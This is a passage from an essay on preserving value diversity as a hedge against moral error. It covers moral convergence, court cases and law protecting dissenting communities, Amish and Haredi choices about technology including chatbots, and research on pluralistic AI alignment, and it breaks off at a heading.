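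A person can believe in moral progress without agreeing with Huemer about moral truth. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology*, for example, explains progress by cultural evolution and rejects the realist account of it. Relativists depart further from Huemer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes a crude version of relativism in which people who call something wrong are only reporting their own attitude. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it isn't, both statements can be true. On this view, agreement among ten communities shows only that they share an attitude, and doesn't raise the odds that the attitude is correct. A common objection is that Jane and Eric plainly do disagree. A relativist who accepts MacAskill's substitute for moral truth, ideal reflection, can still want variety, but no amount of agreement would show that the alternatives were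 no longer needed.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that most people would be unlikely to both settle on the correct moral view and be moved to act on it, even after long reflection under good conditions with help from very capable AI. This is a reason to doubt that people could let variety fade after such reflection.

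People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. Forethought argues that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end when everyone has plenty of them. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might then want to turn people into beings in undifferentiated bliss, a life that someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want could find nearly worthless. People also haven't reflected very much so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

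Better advice may not help people who don't want it. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. These advisers could also move everyone's values in the same direction without making those values more alike, as chatbots did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

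The central argument is that people are unlikely to converge on the same moral view whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view will probably seem strange to most people, who may learn it without caring, or avoid learning it because they don't want to be moved by it. If there are not, nothing would lead people who start from different intuitions to the same view. Even two committed utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently.

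Forethought asks for this much agreement because it expects few futures to come close to the best possible one. It places more hope in moral trade by a minority that finds the right view. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. Extortion, a danger that Ord also saw in moral trade, could undo much of the gain from trade, because on many moral views the harm from carrying out even a few threats would outweigh a great deal of good.

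On this account, diversity has to last until people have made the largest irreversible decisions, such as who gets the resources of space, and the minority needs its own resources and protection from threats.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, has a more basic doubt. He thinks nobody yet understands what makes philosophical reasoning go well, so we don't know what good reflection is. Forethought's argument illustrates the difficulty. Anyone who reflects has to decide how far to trust their first intuitions, how much to favour simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Different choices could lead to different moralities, and people don't agree on how to tell which choices are right.

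If Dai is right, a society can't set a date for reflection to end and then discard the views that have lost by that date. It would need to preserve different conclusions and also different ways of reflecting, such as religious study, philosophical argument and Mill's experiments in living, because people who all reason by one method may share its mistakes.

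## Protecting communities that dissent

A value system survives as a way of life only if some people can keep living by it. Ordinary laws often make that hard unintentionally, because most laws on schooling, land or inheritance assume the majority's way of life. A community that differs can ask for an exemption, and also for powers and resources of its own, such as self-government, schools, land, public money, official use of its language, or control over data about its members. An exemption is usually the easiest of these to grant, but it only removes an obstacle, and a community with no land or income may die out anyway.

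### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The best-known exemption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, Amish fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16, and a county court fined each father $5. Before the trial, their lawyer proposed a compromise already in use in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent rejected it.

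The fathers believed that high school would teach their children to compete and seek worldly success at the age when they should be learning Amish work and faith. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community. Wisconsin accepted that the fathers were sincere but argued that citizens need education to vote and support themselves, and that children who later left the Amish would be unprepared.

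Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, thought one or two more years of school would add little for children who had already completed eight years and were learning to farm. None of the Green County Amish was known to have committed a crime or received public assistance. Burger also came close to the hedge argument. He wrote that religious orders that cut themselves off from the world had preserved important Western values in the Middle Ages, and that there could be "no assumption that today's majority is 'right'" and the Amish wrong.

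Wisconsin v. Yoder protects only a narrow kind of dissenter. Burger relied on three centuries of Amish history and thought that few other groups could show as much. He also excluded ways of life that rest on secular reasons, such as Thoreau's withdrawal to Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time. Congress had set similar limits when it exempted groups like the Amish from Social Security taxes. To qualify, a sect must have existed since the end of 1950 and look after its own dependants, and its members must give up the benefits. Old communities have shown that they can survive, but that is the only reason to prefer them to new or secular ones as a hedge against unknown errors.

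Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because two of the three children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, had not testified about what they wanted. The third, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her religion was her only reason for leaving school, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that leaving school so early would shut that child out of the "new and amazing world of diversity". He wanted Wisconsin's courts to hear the children before granting the exemption. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that the children wanted to go to school.

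Burger saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, but Douglas cited a loss of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. Justice Byron White, who voted with Burger, also noted that many children left. Douglas was right that this made the children's interests central. His remedy of asking the children in court is less convincing, because a 14-year-old who has to contradict her parents there and then go home with them may not say what she thinks.

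### From the Amish to everyone else

Several lower courts treated *Yoder* as a special case until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Mahmoud v. Taylor* in 2025. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters into elementary schools. The county at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, but later ended that option. Parents of several faiths sued, and the Court voted six to three to order the county to notify them of such lessons and excuse their children while the case continued. If a school policy substantially interferes with a child's religious development, the government must now show that the policy is narrowly designed to serve an interest of the highest importance, even if the policy applies to everyone.

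Some people suggested that unhappy parents could use private schools. Justice Samuel Alito answered that many private schools in the county cost $10,000 or more a year, so many families couldn't afford to leave the public schools. Similarly, people with no money can't afford to leave a religious community, even if they are formally free to do so.

In *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, Uddin reads the ruling as a defence of pluralism. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent also appeals to pluralism, because public schools let children of all backgrounds practise living together. She feared that schools would avoid disputes by dropping contested material. Both concerns matter to a hedge against value error. Opt-outs help parents pass on minority values, but reduce what their children learn about other people's values. If Sotomayor is right, the majority's children will learn less too.

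Courts have been much less willing to grant exemptions that endanger other people. New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. In December 2025 the Supreme Court told a federal appeals court to reconsider the schools' case in light of *Mahmoud*. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* reports that the justices had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. But the Second Circuit ruled against the schools again in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The judges reasoned that a vaccine rule doesn't expose children to teaching against their parents' faith, and that the state had been worried about exactly this kind of school, where almost nobody is vaccinated. In September 2026 the Supreme Court refused a Catholic mother's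 request for an exemption in New York (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y.*).

### Schools, land, money and data

The right to run a separate school is older than *Yoder*. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that required children to attend public schools, and denied that a state has any general power "to standardize its children". Parents still had to pay for private schools themselves. The Netherlands had already gone further in 1917, when a constitutional amendment gave religious schools the same public funding as state schools, provided they met national standards.

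Language rights also depend on who runs the schools. In *Mahe v. Alberta* (1990), a case brought by French-speaking parents in Edmonton, Canada's Supreme Court held that where there are enough pupils, the minority must have a share in managing the teaching as well as lessons in French. Otherwise an English-speaking board could decide what French-speaking children learned.

Exemptions do little for people whose religion depends on a place they don't own. In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed a road through forest sacred to several Native American peoples because the land was federal. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court recognised the Tsilhqot'in people's title to more than 1,700 square kilometres. They can decide how to use the land and keep the income from it, and the government must either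 get their consent or have a strong public justification for overriding them.

Data can also be used against a community's wishes. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used it to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, about which the tribe had its own beliefs. In 2010 the university settled the resulting lawsuits by paying 41 members a total of $700,000 and returning the samples. First Nations in Canada now promote a rule, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), that a community should decide who collects and uses data about it.

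Public funding could help the new communities that *Yoder* leaves out. Muldoon proposes that groups bargain over rights and public goods, and that the state fund small experiments in living that attract enough support. A symposium on his book in Syndicate gives the example of Lakota believers who care more about keeping climbers off Devils Tower, a sacred site in Wyoming, during rituals than about the right to preach in public, and who would give up some other public good in exchange. The philosopher Arnold Farr objects that groups don't bargain as equals. A people who lost their land by force would have to give something up for access to it, so any such scheme should settle claims for past wrongs before the bargaining starts.

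### The UN Declaration

Many of these rights appear in the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. The declaration covers self-government in local affairs, schools in indigenous languages, traditional lands and control of cultural heritage. States are to consult indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. The rights belong equally to men and women, and indigenous institutions must respect international human rights standards.

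The declaration doesn't bind states as a treaty does. Some articles restate duties that states already have under international law, and the others become enforceable only if a country gives them legal force. British Columbia passed a law in 2019 to bring its laws into line with the declaration. The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations then challenged an online mineral claims registry. JFK Law's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* explains that prospectors could use the registry to claim minerals on public land without anyone consulting the First Nations affected. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal held that the 2019 law gave the declaration immediate legal effect. According to Cuthbertson, Macleod and Proudfoot, judges must use the declaration to interpret provincial laws, but it creates no new substantive rights by itself.

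### How far a community may govern its members

Self-government also gives a community power over its own dissenters. Santa Clara Pueblo, a self-governing tribe in New Mexico, granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez's children grew up in the pueblo, but they couldn't vote there or inherit her home. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised federal courts to hear her claim against the tribe.

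Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and no community may impose its ideals on outsiders. A community could restrict its members in ways that a state may not, because they could leave. Nozick thought that no single society would suit everyone and that nobody could design the best one in advance, so people should try many and abandon the failures. He admitted that children were a difficulty, since they need to hear about alternatives that their community may want to hide.

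In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Nobody may force members of a community to stay, but the state doesn't have to make leaving easy or ensure that the community's rules are fair. He warns that a state strong enough to correct every illiberal community may itself be wrong, and would then impose its mistake on everyone. This is close to the argument for diversity as a hedge against value error. But Kukathas also denies that communities are entitled to public support, and without it many small ones would struggle to keep their land and their young people.

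In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, from internal restrictions, which limit its members' basic freedoms. He supports many external protections, because people need a secure culture to have meaningful choices, and opposes internal restrictions. Some laws do both. If a tribe owns its land in common, outsiders can't buy it, but members can't borrow against it to start a business. Kymlicka is also reluctant to let outside courts force liberal rules on self-governing peoples, so he could condemn a tribe's membership rule without wanting federal judges to overturn it.

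Susan Moller Okin replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that Kymlicka's test misses much of what happens at home. A community may let women vote and speak freely while its customs push girls into early marriage and housework. Older women may defend these customs, so Okin wanted governments to consult younger women before granting rights to a group.

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry opposed most exemptions from laws because he favored equal citizenship. He argued that if a law has a good enough purpose, everyone should obey it, and if it doesn't, legislators should usually repeal it rather than exempt some people. His approach would treat Thoreau and the Amish alike, but it relies on the majority, which may be mistaken, to judge which purposes are good enough.

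Kymlicka's distinction is the most useful of these for a hedge, provided someone also makes Okin's check. External protections preserve an alternative, while internal restrictions make it harder to learn whether the alternative is any good. Cases are hard when only outsiders could end an internal restriction quickly. Santa Clara's members voted to change their rule in 2012, but by then Martinez's children had lived without membership for decades.

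### What makes an exit right real

Nozick and Kukathas rely on members' freedom to leave, but that freedom is of little use to someone who has never learned how other people live. To leave, members need some contact with outsiders, a grasp of the wider society's language and enough schooling to find work. White wrote in *Yoder* that it would have been "a very different case" if the Amish had refused all schooling. Okin argued in later work that girls often have less education and marry earlier, so those with the strongest reasons to leave may be the least able to.

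People who leave a community also need money. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled members who joined another church. The colony owned all property communally, and Canada's Supreme Court refused the expelled members any share of it. Barry distinguished losses that a community may fairly impose, such as exclusion from its worship, from those it may not, such as the loss of a job. By this reasoning, a colony should at least give people who leave enough to start again. Alternatively, the state could pay, so that a poor colony would not have to sell its land.

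People who leave a community need somewhere to live and others who will help them. Footsteps, a New York organisation, provides this support to people leaving ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities. Some parents will stay if leaving means losing their children. Chava Weisberger left a Hasidic community in New York after agreeing in her divorce to raise her children as Hasidic Jews. In 2015 a judge gave custody to their father, largely because she had stopped following Hasidic practice. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2017 and held that a court could not make her practise a religion to keep her children.

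### When leaving shrinks the community

Easier exit can leave too few people to keep a way of life going. If couples average c children who reach adulthood, a share e of each generation leaves, and nobody joins, each generation is (c/2) × (1 − e) times the size of the last. With two children per couple and 10% leaving, a community falls to 59% of its original size after five generations. If 30% leave, it falls to 17%. But with six children per couple, it grows by 50% each generation even if half the children leave. Hostetler testified in *Yoder* that the Amish had grown for 50 years while losing members. Exit is therefore a much greater threat to communities with small families and few converts.

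Outsiders can make it easier for members to stay by funding local jobs and schools that teach both the community's language and the majority's, so that young people don't have to choose between home and a career. This is better than making it harder to leave, which would wrong the members. Communities can also let people come back after trying life elsewhere, since those who return bring useful knowledge of both ways of life.

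The economist Albert Hirschman described another drawback of easy exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The members who care most about a problem may be the first to leave, so fewer people remain to press for reform. A community that loses its critics may become more rigid. Members therefore also need to be able to dissent without leaving. Secret ballots, seats for women and young adults on governing councils, and rules that stop leaders from taking away a critic's home or job can all help.

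### How protection fails

A community may have rights on paper but little control over its land or income. British Columbia's registry continued to grant mineral claims without consultation after the province passed its 2019 Indigenous rights law. To detect such failures, someone should check how much land and money the community controls and how often its objections change official decisions.

Protecting a community can also strengthen its leaders in ways that harm its members. In 1985 India's Supreme Court ordered the former husband of Shah Bano, an elderly Muslim woman, to continue supporting her. Muslim organisations protested, and in 1986 Parliament passed a law that appeared to limit such support to about three months after a divorce. Many Muslim women had opposed the change, but the government listened mainly to male religious leaders. Private interviews with women, young adults and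 people who have left a community can show whether its leaders represent their views.

A community that depends on outside services may survive only on the terms of whoever provides them. If a government pays for a school, appoints its teachers and sets its exams, it can change what the school teaches or cut the budget and close it. One test of a school's dependence is how long it could stay open without government money. But it is unfair to expect complete self-sufficiency from people whose land others have taken, and they may need a permanent endowment that officials can't withdraw.

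Outsiders may also pay to preserve a custom's appearance rather than its use. Some Kayan women, refugees from Myanmar who wear brass coils around their necks, lived in Thai villages that charged tourists to see them. In 2008 the UN refugee agency complained that Thai authorities were refusing to let some of them leave for Finland and New Zealand, which had offered to take them. A custom is more likely to be a living practice if people follow it when no visitors are present and use it to decide matters important to them, such as whom to marry or how to divide land.

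## How the Amish and other communities choose technology

The Amish still decide together which technologies to accept. Members of each church district agree on which devices they may own and where they may keep them. Many Amish use solar panels, pesticides and genetically modified maize, although some outsiders think they reject technology.

An Amish district has 20 to 40 households and its own rules, called the Ordnung (German for "order"). Few districts write these rules down. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, people promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptised as young adults, and the church may excommunicate those who break the promise.

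### From trial to rule

A decision often starts when someone wants a device for work. In The Technium's *Amish Hackers*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says this person usually asks his bishop for permission, and the bishop agrees on condition that he give the device up if it turns out to harm him or others. His family and neighbours then watch what happens. Kelly heard that the first Amish to ask for mobile phones were two ministers who also worked as contractors. Their bishops suggested keeping the phones in the vans of their hired drivers, and when this seemed to work, other people did the same.

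The Amish want to know how a device affects families and the community. In *Amish Technology*, Wetmore (2007) found that they choose technologies that promote humility, equality and simplicity. They also favour ones that keep them visibly different from everyone else. A buggy does both, since all buggies look much alike and go at about the same speed. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises Wetmore's study, quotes a minister who said his church asks how inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church".

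The Amish sometimes reject a technology after trying it. When a few Amish got credit cards, some farmers ran up debts and their families had to rescue them, so the elders ruled against the cards.

Members review the whole Ordnung twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services. The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The leaders are all men. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he can slow a change by keeping it off the agenda, or let it through by ignoring it. Members can also reopen a question years later and tell people to give up something they have been using.

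In practice the process is less orderly than this. Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* reproduces a talk by a man from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who belongs to the Old Order, the traditional branch of the Amish. He said that there is "no exact way" in which change occurs. Individuals respond to practical needs, changes come in gradually, and the church seldom approves them formally. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes repeatedly meeting people who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it. So a district lets people experiment and keeps the power to stop them, rather than voting on each new device.

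### The telephone at the end of the lane

Around 1900, farmers in Lancaster County strung telephone lines between their farms, sometimes using their fence wire, and some Amish families joined in. Umble (2003) argues in *Sinful Network or Divine Service* that the telephone threatened a religious life built on worship, work and visits in one another's homes. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account of a dispute in about 1910, when two women gossiped over the line about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The dispute reached the church, and the bishops and ministers decided that members should not have telephones.

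Some members refused to give theirs up. The church split that year, and a fifth of its members left. The group that left, now called the Beachy Amish, attributes the split more to a disagreement about shunning, the practice of avoiding people the church has expelled. The Beachy Amish later accepted cars and electricity.

The Old Order Mennonites, who lived nearby and came from the same religious tradition, made a different choice about telephones. In 1907 their bishop, hoping to avoid a split, barred only the clergy from having them. Umble points out that both groups still drive buggies, speak German and thrive. Since the Mennonites evidently survived with telephones in their houses, the ban itself can't be what preserved the Amish. The Amish ability to agree on a rule and keep to it is a more likely explanation.

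The Amish later softened the ban. Families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, and by 1950 most Old Order districts allowed a telephone if several households shared it and it stood away from the house. In Kevin Miller's *Technological Prudence* (2011), a young Amish man says that people use a telephone less if they have to walk a quarter of a mile to it. They can still call a doctor or a customer, but they are unlikely to walk that far for a chat. The New Order Amish, who broke away in the 1960s, have allowed telephones in the house from the start.

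Once people had mobile phones, distance no longer limited phone use. Building contractors began using them in the 1990s, and opposition grew after about 2007, when phones began to offer fast internet access. Some districts have since had members replace their mobile phones with a box that connects an ordinary telephone to the mobile network. Ems describes one settlement's version, meant for about 100 construction crews. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, can't send texts, and is awkward to carry. The crew shares it, so everybody can hear the call.

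These rules burden some people more than others. The leaders of 1910 blamed women's gossip, and Kelly found that women welcomed mobile phones because they don't drive and have relatives far away.

### Power tools without a power line

The Amish object to mains electricity mostly because of what comes with it. Nolt explains that once every room has a socket, a family has in effect already decided to accept whatever plugs in. Farms could manage without mains electricity, but the Lancaster speaker recalled that the cost of farms doubled or tripled in less than 15 years from the 1970s, so many sons had to go into trades instead. According to CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, the Amish wanted their own workshops so that members wouldn't have to work for outsiders, and workshops without power tools couldn't compete.

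Their solution was compressed air. A diesel engine behind the shop drives a compressor, which fills a tank. Pipes carry the air around the building, and a hose connects each tool to a pipe. Mechanics buy an ordinary electric saw or sander and replace its motor with an air-driven one. As one minister told Wetmore, nobody Amish has yet "figured out how to run a television with an air compressor", so the shop gets the power it needs without the rest of what electricity brings.

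The limit has still shifted. Compressed air spread from workshops to kitchens, where it runs blenders and sewing machines. At a trade show with more than a hundred vendors, Wyoming Public Media (2013) found that each technology the Amish adopted tended to create a need for another. Some districts now allow inverters, which turn power from a diesel engine into household current that could run a television. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* reports that many churches have also accepted battery-powered hand tools.

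The system also relies on people with looser rules. Kelly visited a Mennonite who makes parts for air motors on a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine, which runs on electricity.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

*Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (QOSHE, 2026), a repost of a *New York Magazine* article, reports that some Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, use AI. It describes an Old Order congregation that bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. Daniel Wengerd, one of its ministers, used a chatbot to help him write a Valentine's note to his wife. His relative Lewis Wengerd called ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone when he needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer nearby.

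Few Amish have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites a local historian's estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried it. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people. Most uses are for business, such as emails, contracts and production figures. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking company employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Another relative liked that he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

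Lewis's call exposes a weakness in the Amish method. Distance, shared ownership and bulky equipment limit the use of a device, but people can reach a chatbot through a device their church approved long ago. Whether this weakens the hedge against value error depends partly on what they ask. Having a chatbot check a contract is unlikely to change anybody's values. But if Amish people begin to ask it about marriage or child-rearing, they will get much the same advice as everyone else, and a rule about screens won't prevent that.

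### Growth and who stays

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America, in 3,285 districts. The population has grown 32% since 2017. The profile says it doubles about every 20 years, though its figures since 2017 imply about 22. At least 85% of Amish children join the church as adults.

Large families explain most of the growth. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, compared with 1.5 for American women in general. He said he could find only 154 outsiders who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years. If all the children survived, about two-thirds of each generation would have to leave for the population to stop growing.

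The stricter churches tend to have more children. In and around Holmes County, women average 7.8 births in the conservative Dan churches, 6.1 in the Old Order and 5.8 in the New Order, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community*. An earlier study found an average of 10.4 among the very strict Swartzentruber Amish.

Differences in births can't explain everything, though. *Amish Population Pyramids*, by Colyer, Stein and colleagues, used a 2010 directory of the same settlement and found that the Dan and Old Order churches were growing fast, while the New Order had an age structure typical of a population that isn't growing. With nearly six births per woman, the New Order should have been growing quickly too. The most likely explanation is that many of its young people leave, perhaps often for churches that allow cars. This fits the idea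 that strictness helps a community keep its members, but it doesn't isolate the effect of technology, because the New Order also differs in its beliefs.

Work within the community probably helps too, since young people can earn a living without leaving their relatives or their language. But giving up farming hasn't always led people to leave the community. In the Geauga settlement in Ohio, most men had become wage labourers by about 2002, and no more of their children left than before.

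### Haredi Jews and rabbinic approval

Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews also restrict technology, but they rely much more on rabbis' rulings. In Israel, a rabbinical committee approves "kosher" mobile phones, which block the internet and usually text messages. These phones have their own number ranges, so schools can often tell from a parent's number whether the phone is approved, and some turn away children whose parents use other phones. People who need the internet for work can install filters that block forbidden material. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New Square, New York, forbade their followers to use AI.

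The Amish and Haredi methods differ in who decides and when. Amish members try a device first and judge it by its effects on people they know, while rabbis can ban a service before anyone in the community has used it. Rabbis can therefore respond much faster to a chatbot on a flip phone. But without a trial, the community doesn't see how the service would affect its members, and if leading rabbis make a mistake, many thousands of people follow it. Amish districts, by contrast, can reach different decisions and compare the results. The restrictions also suit different places. Haredi Jews mostly live in cities, where a telephone booth at the end of the lane is impractical, so they limit what the phone can do.

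Outsiders have begun to take an interest. KOTA's *America mocked the Amish and other groups over technology* (2026), an opinion piece, argued that Hasidic limits on smartphones looked less backward after Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims that its platforms had harmed children. The settlement doesn't prove that the rabbis were right, but people who now doubt the majority's choice can look at communities that chose differently.

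### If everyone else relies on AI

The Amish have kept the telephone out of most of their houses for more than a century while changing almost every detail of the rule. A community can evidently refuse a technology selectively and for generations. Kelly thinks outsiders lack the Amish ability to give something up as a group. That ability may be more useful to preserve than any particular Amish rule. The 3,285 Amish districts represent far fewer independent moral views, because they share one faith and one ancestry.

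The Amish also depend on people who live differently. The United States exempts them from high school and some taxes, and other people's children serve in the army that defends them. They sell furniture to outsiders, hire drivers and go to hospital when they are seriously ill. They can refuse a technology only while the people they deal with are willing to do without it too.

Most institutions still have to serve people who don't use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 51% of American adults, and 77% of those aged 65 and over, never used chatbots. *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports that 12% of employed adults used AI daily at work. The Amish benefit from these other non-users. Suppose a public office spends $60,000 a year on a counter where people can talk to a clerk. If 6,000 people use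 it, each visitor costs $10. If all but 200 move to an AI service, each remaining visitor costs $300, and somebody will propose closing the counter.

Work and land are harder to protect. If competitors who use AI can make furniture much more cheaply, Amish workshops will have to adopt AI, charge more for handwork or close. If owners who use AI can also earn more from land, they may outbid Amish buyers. Rising prices have already made it harder for the Amish to buy land in Lancaster County, and they responded by starting businesses and founding settlements elsewhere, including 43 in the year to June 2026. But they have never had to adapt to expensive land while their trades were also losing customers.

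Governments and firms can keep refusal affordable in a few ways:

- **Offline access.** Public bodies can accept paper forms for taxes, benefits and licences, and put shared terminals with a human helper in libraries, where some Amish already use the web.
- **Cash.** New York City and New Jersey require most shops to take it.
- **Human contact.** European Union law already gives people a right to human review of many important decisions made entirely by machine. A staffed telephone line would help people with more ordinary problems.
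- **Simple connections.** A furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online told Ems that he kept his business by using a service that turns emails into faxes. Firms can leave room for such services by publishing how their ordering systems work and accepting orders that arrive this way.

Most of these would also help old, poor and disabled people, so governments have reasons to provide them apart from the hedge. Help with land or wages would cost much more and would be hard to justify for the Amish alone.

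### What members give up

The case against the Amish arrangement is that it can harm their own members. Ems, who admires much of it, also reports little formal education, limited medicine, strictly enforced gender roles and shunning that can be devastating. Those who leave after baptism may lose their families. About half of the Amish are under 20. If 15% of these young people leave, more than 30,000 of them will have to make a living in the wider economy, most with eight years of schooling.

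High retention is therefore ambiguous. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, citing Nolt, reports that retention has risen over the past century. Amish life may have become more attractive, with better businesses and more relatives nearby, but leaving may also have become harder because the jobs open to someone who left school at 14 have changed. AI could also make leaving harder if most employers come to expect skills that Amish children never learn. More of them might then stay because they have nowhere else to go, and a planner who counted only members would mistake this for success. Free adult education for anyone who leaves, at any age, would make high retention better evidence that members stay by choice.

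## Keeping the supply of AI systems plural

Few people will follow the Amish and decide as a group which parts of AI to refuse. For everyone else, the range of values available in AI systems depends on who makes them and how. Many organisations could each build a model with its own values, or a few companies could build models that adopt whatever values a user asks for.

Adaptable models are much cheaper, since no community has to train its own, and they can serve groups too small to attract a developer. But the owner of such a model can remove a view for every user with a single update, and a fault in its training may affect every view it expresses. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025) argues for many models, because differences in their design and values would stop one flaw from spreading through every system. This works only if the models differ,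 and their shared training text makes that less likely.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a single model can be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks whether assisted dying should be legal, in a country where 60% of people say yes, 30% say no and 10% would allow it only for the terminally ill.

A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers together. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers from a stated view, such as Catholic teaching, when asked to. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does, so if 60% of people would say yes, the model says yes about 60% of the time.

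Each form of pluralism has a weakness as a hedge against value error. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. In 1700, the abolition of all slavery would have failed the second test, and an Overton-pluralistic chatbot might have left it out. A distributional model would mention a view held by one person in a thousand in about one of every thousand answers, and would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Steering can produce even the rarest views, but only if the user knows to ask for them and the model has learned enough to express them well.

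A hedge against value error needs steerability to keep rare views available and Overton pluralism to show people that other views exist. Distributional pluralism is more useful to researchers who want to predict survey responses.

### Covering the range of views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured which viewpoints LLM answers cover by asking 1,208 Americans whether they felt represented. Participants wrote their own views on three of 60 questions, rated the answers of eight LLMs, and voted on each other's statements. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5, on average, for representing them.

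On average, individual models covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints. Covering just one viewpoint per question would have scored about 17%. Together, the eight models covered 69%, so people who consult several can meet more views, but all eight still missed nearly a third. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's view to an answer can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models and found that people tended to see the ones that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted.

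One cause of poor coverage is that the people who rate answers during training never see the missing ones, so their ratings can't teach a model to give them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers that expressed different values, and gave the same requests to 21 LLMs. The models' English answers leaned so consistently towards secular and self-expressive values that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, a typical number for raters to compare, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values.

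As a remedy, the researchers asked the model for four responses that represented diverse values, and 60% of the sets then included a traditional answer. They trained models on choices among these answers. An AI judge found that the resulting models expressed the intended values better than the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from near 50% when models were trained on ordinary answers.

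Varied answers from one model were even more informative than ordinary answers from 21 models. This is good evidence for the adaptable approach, because a model's usual answers can greatly understate the range of answers it can give. The researchers then used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries.

### Which values yield to prompting

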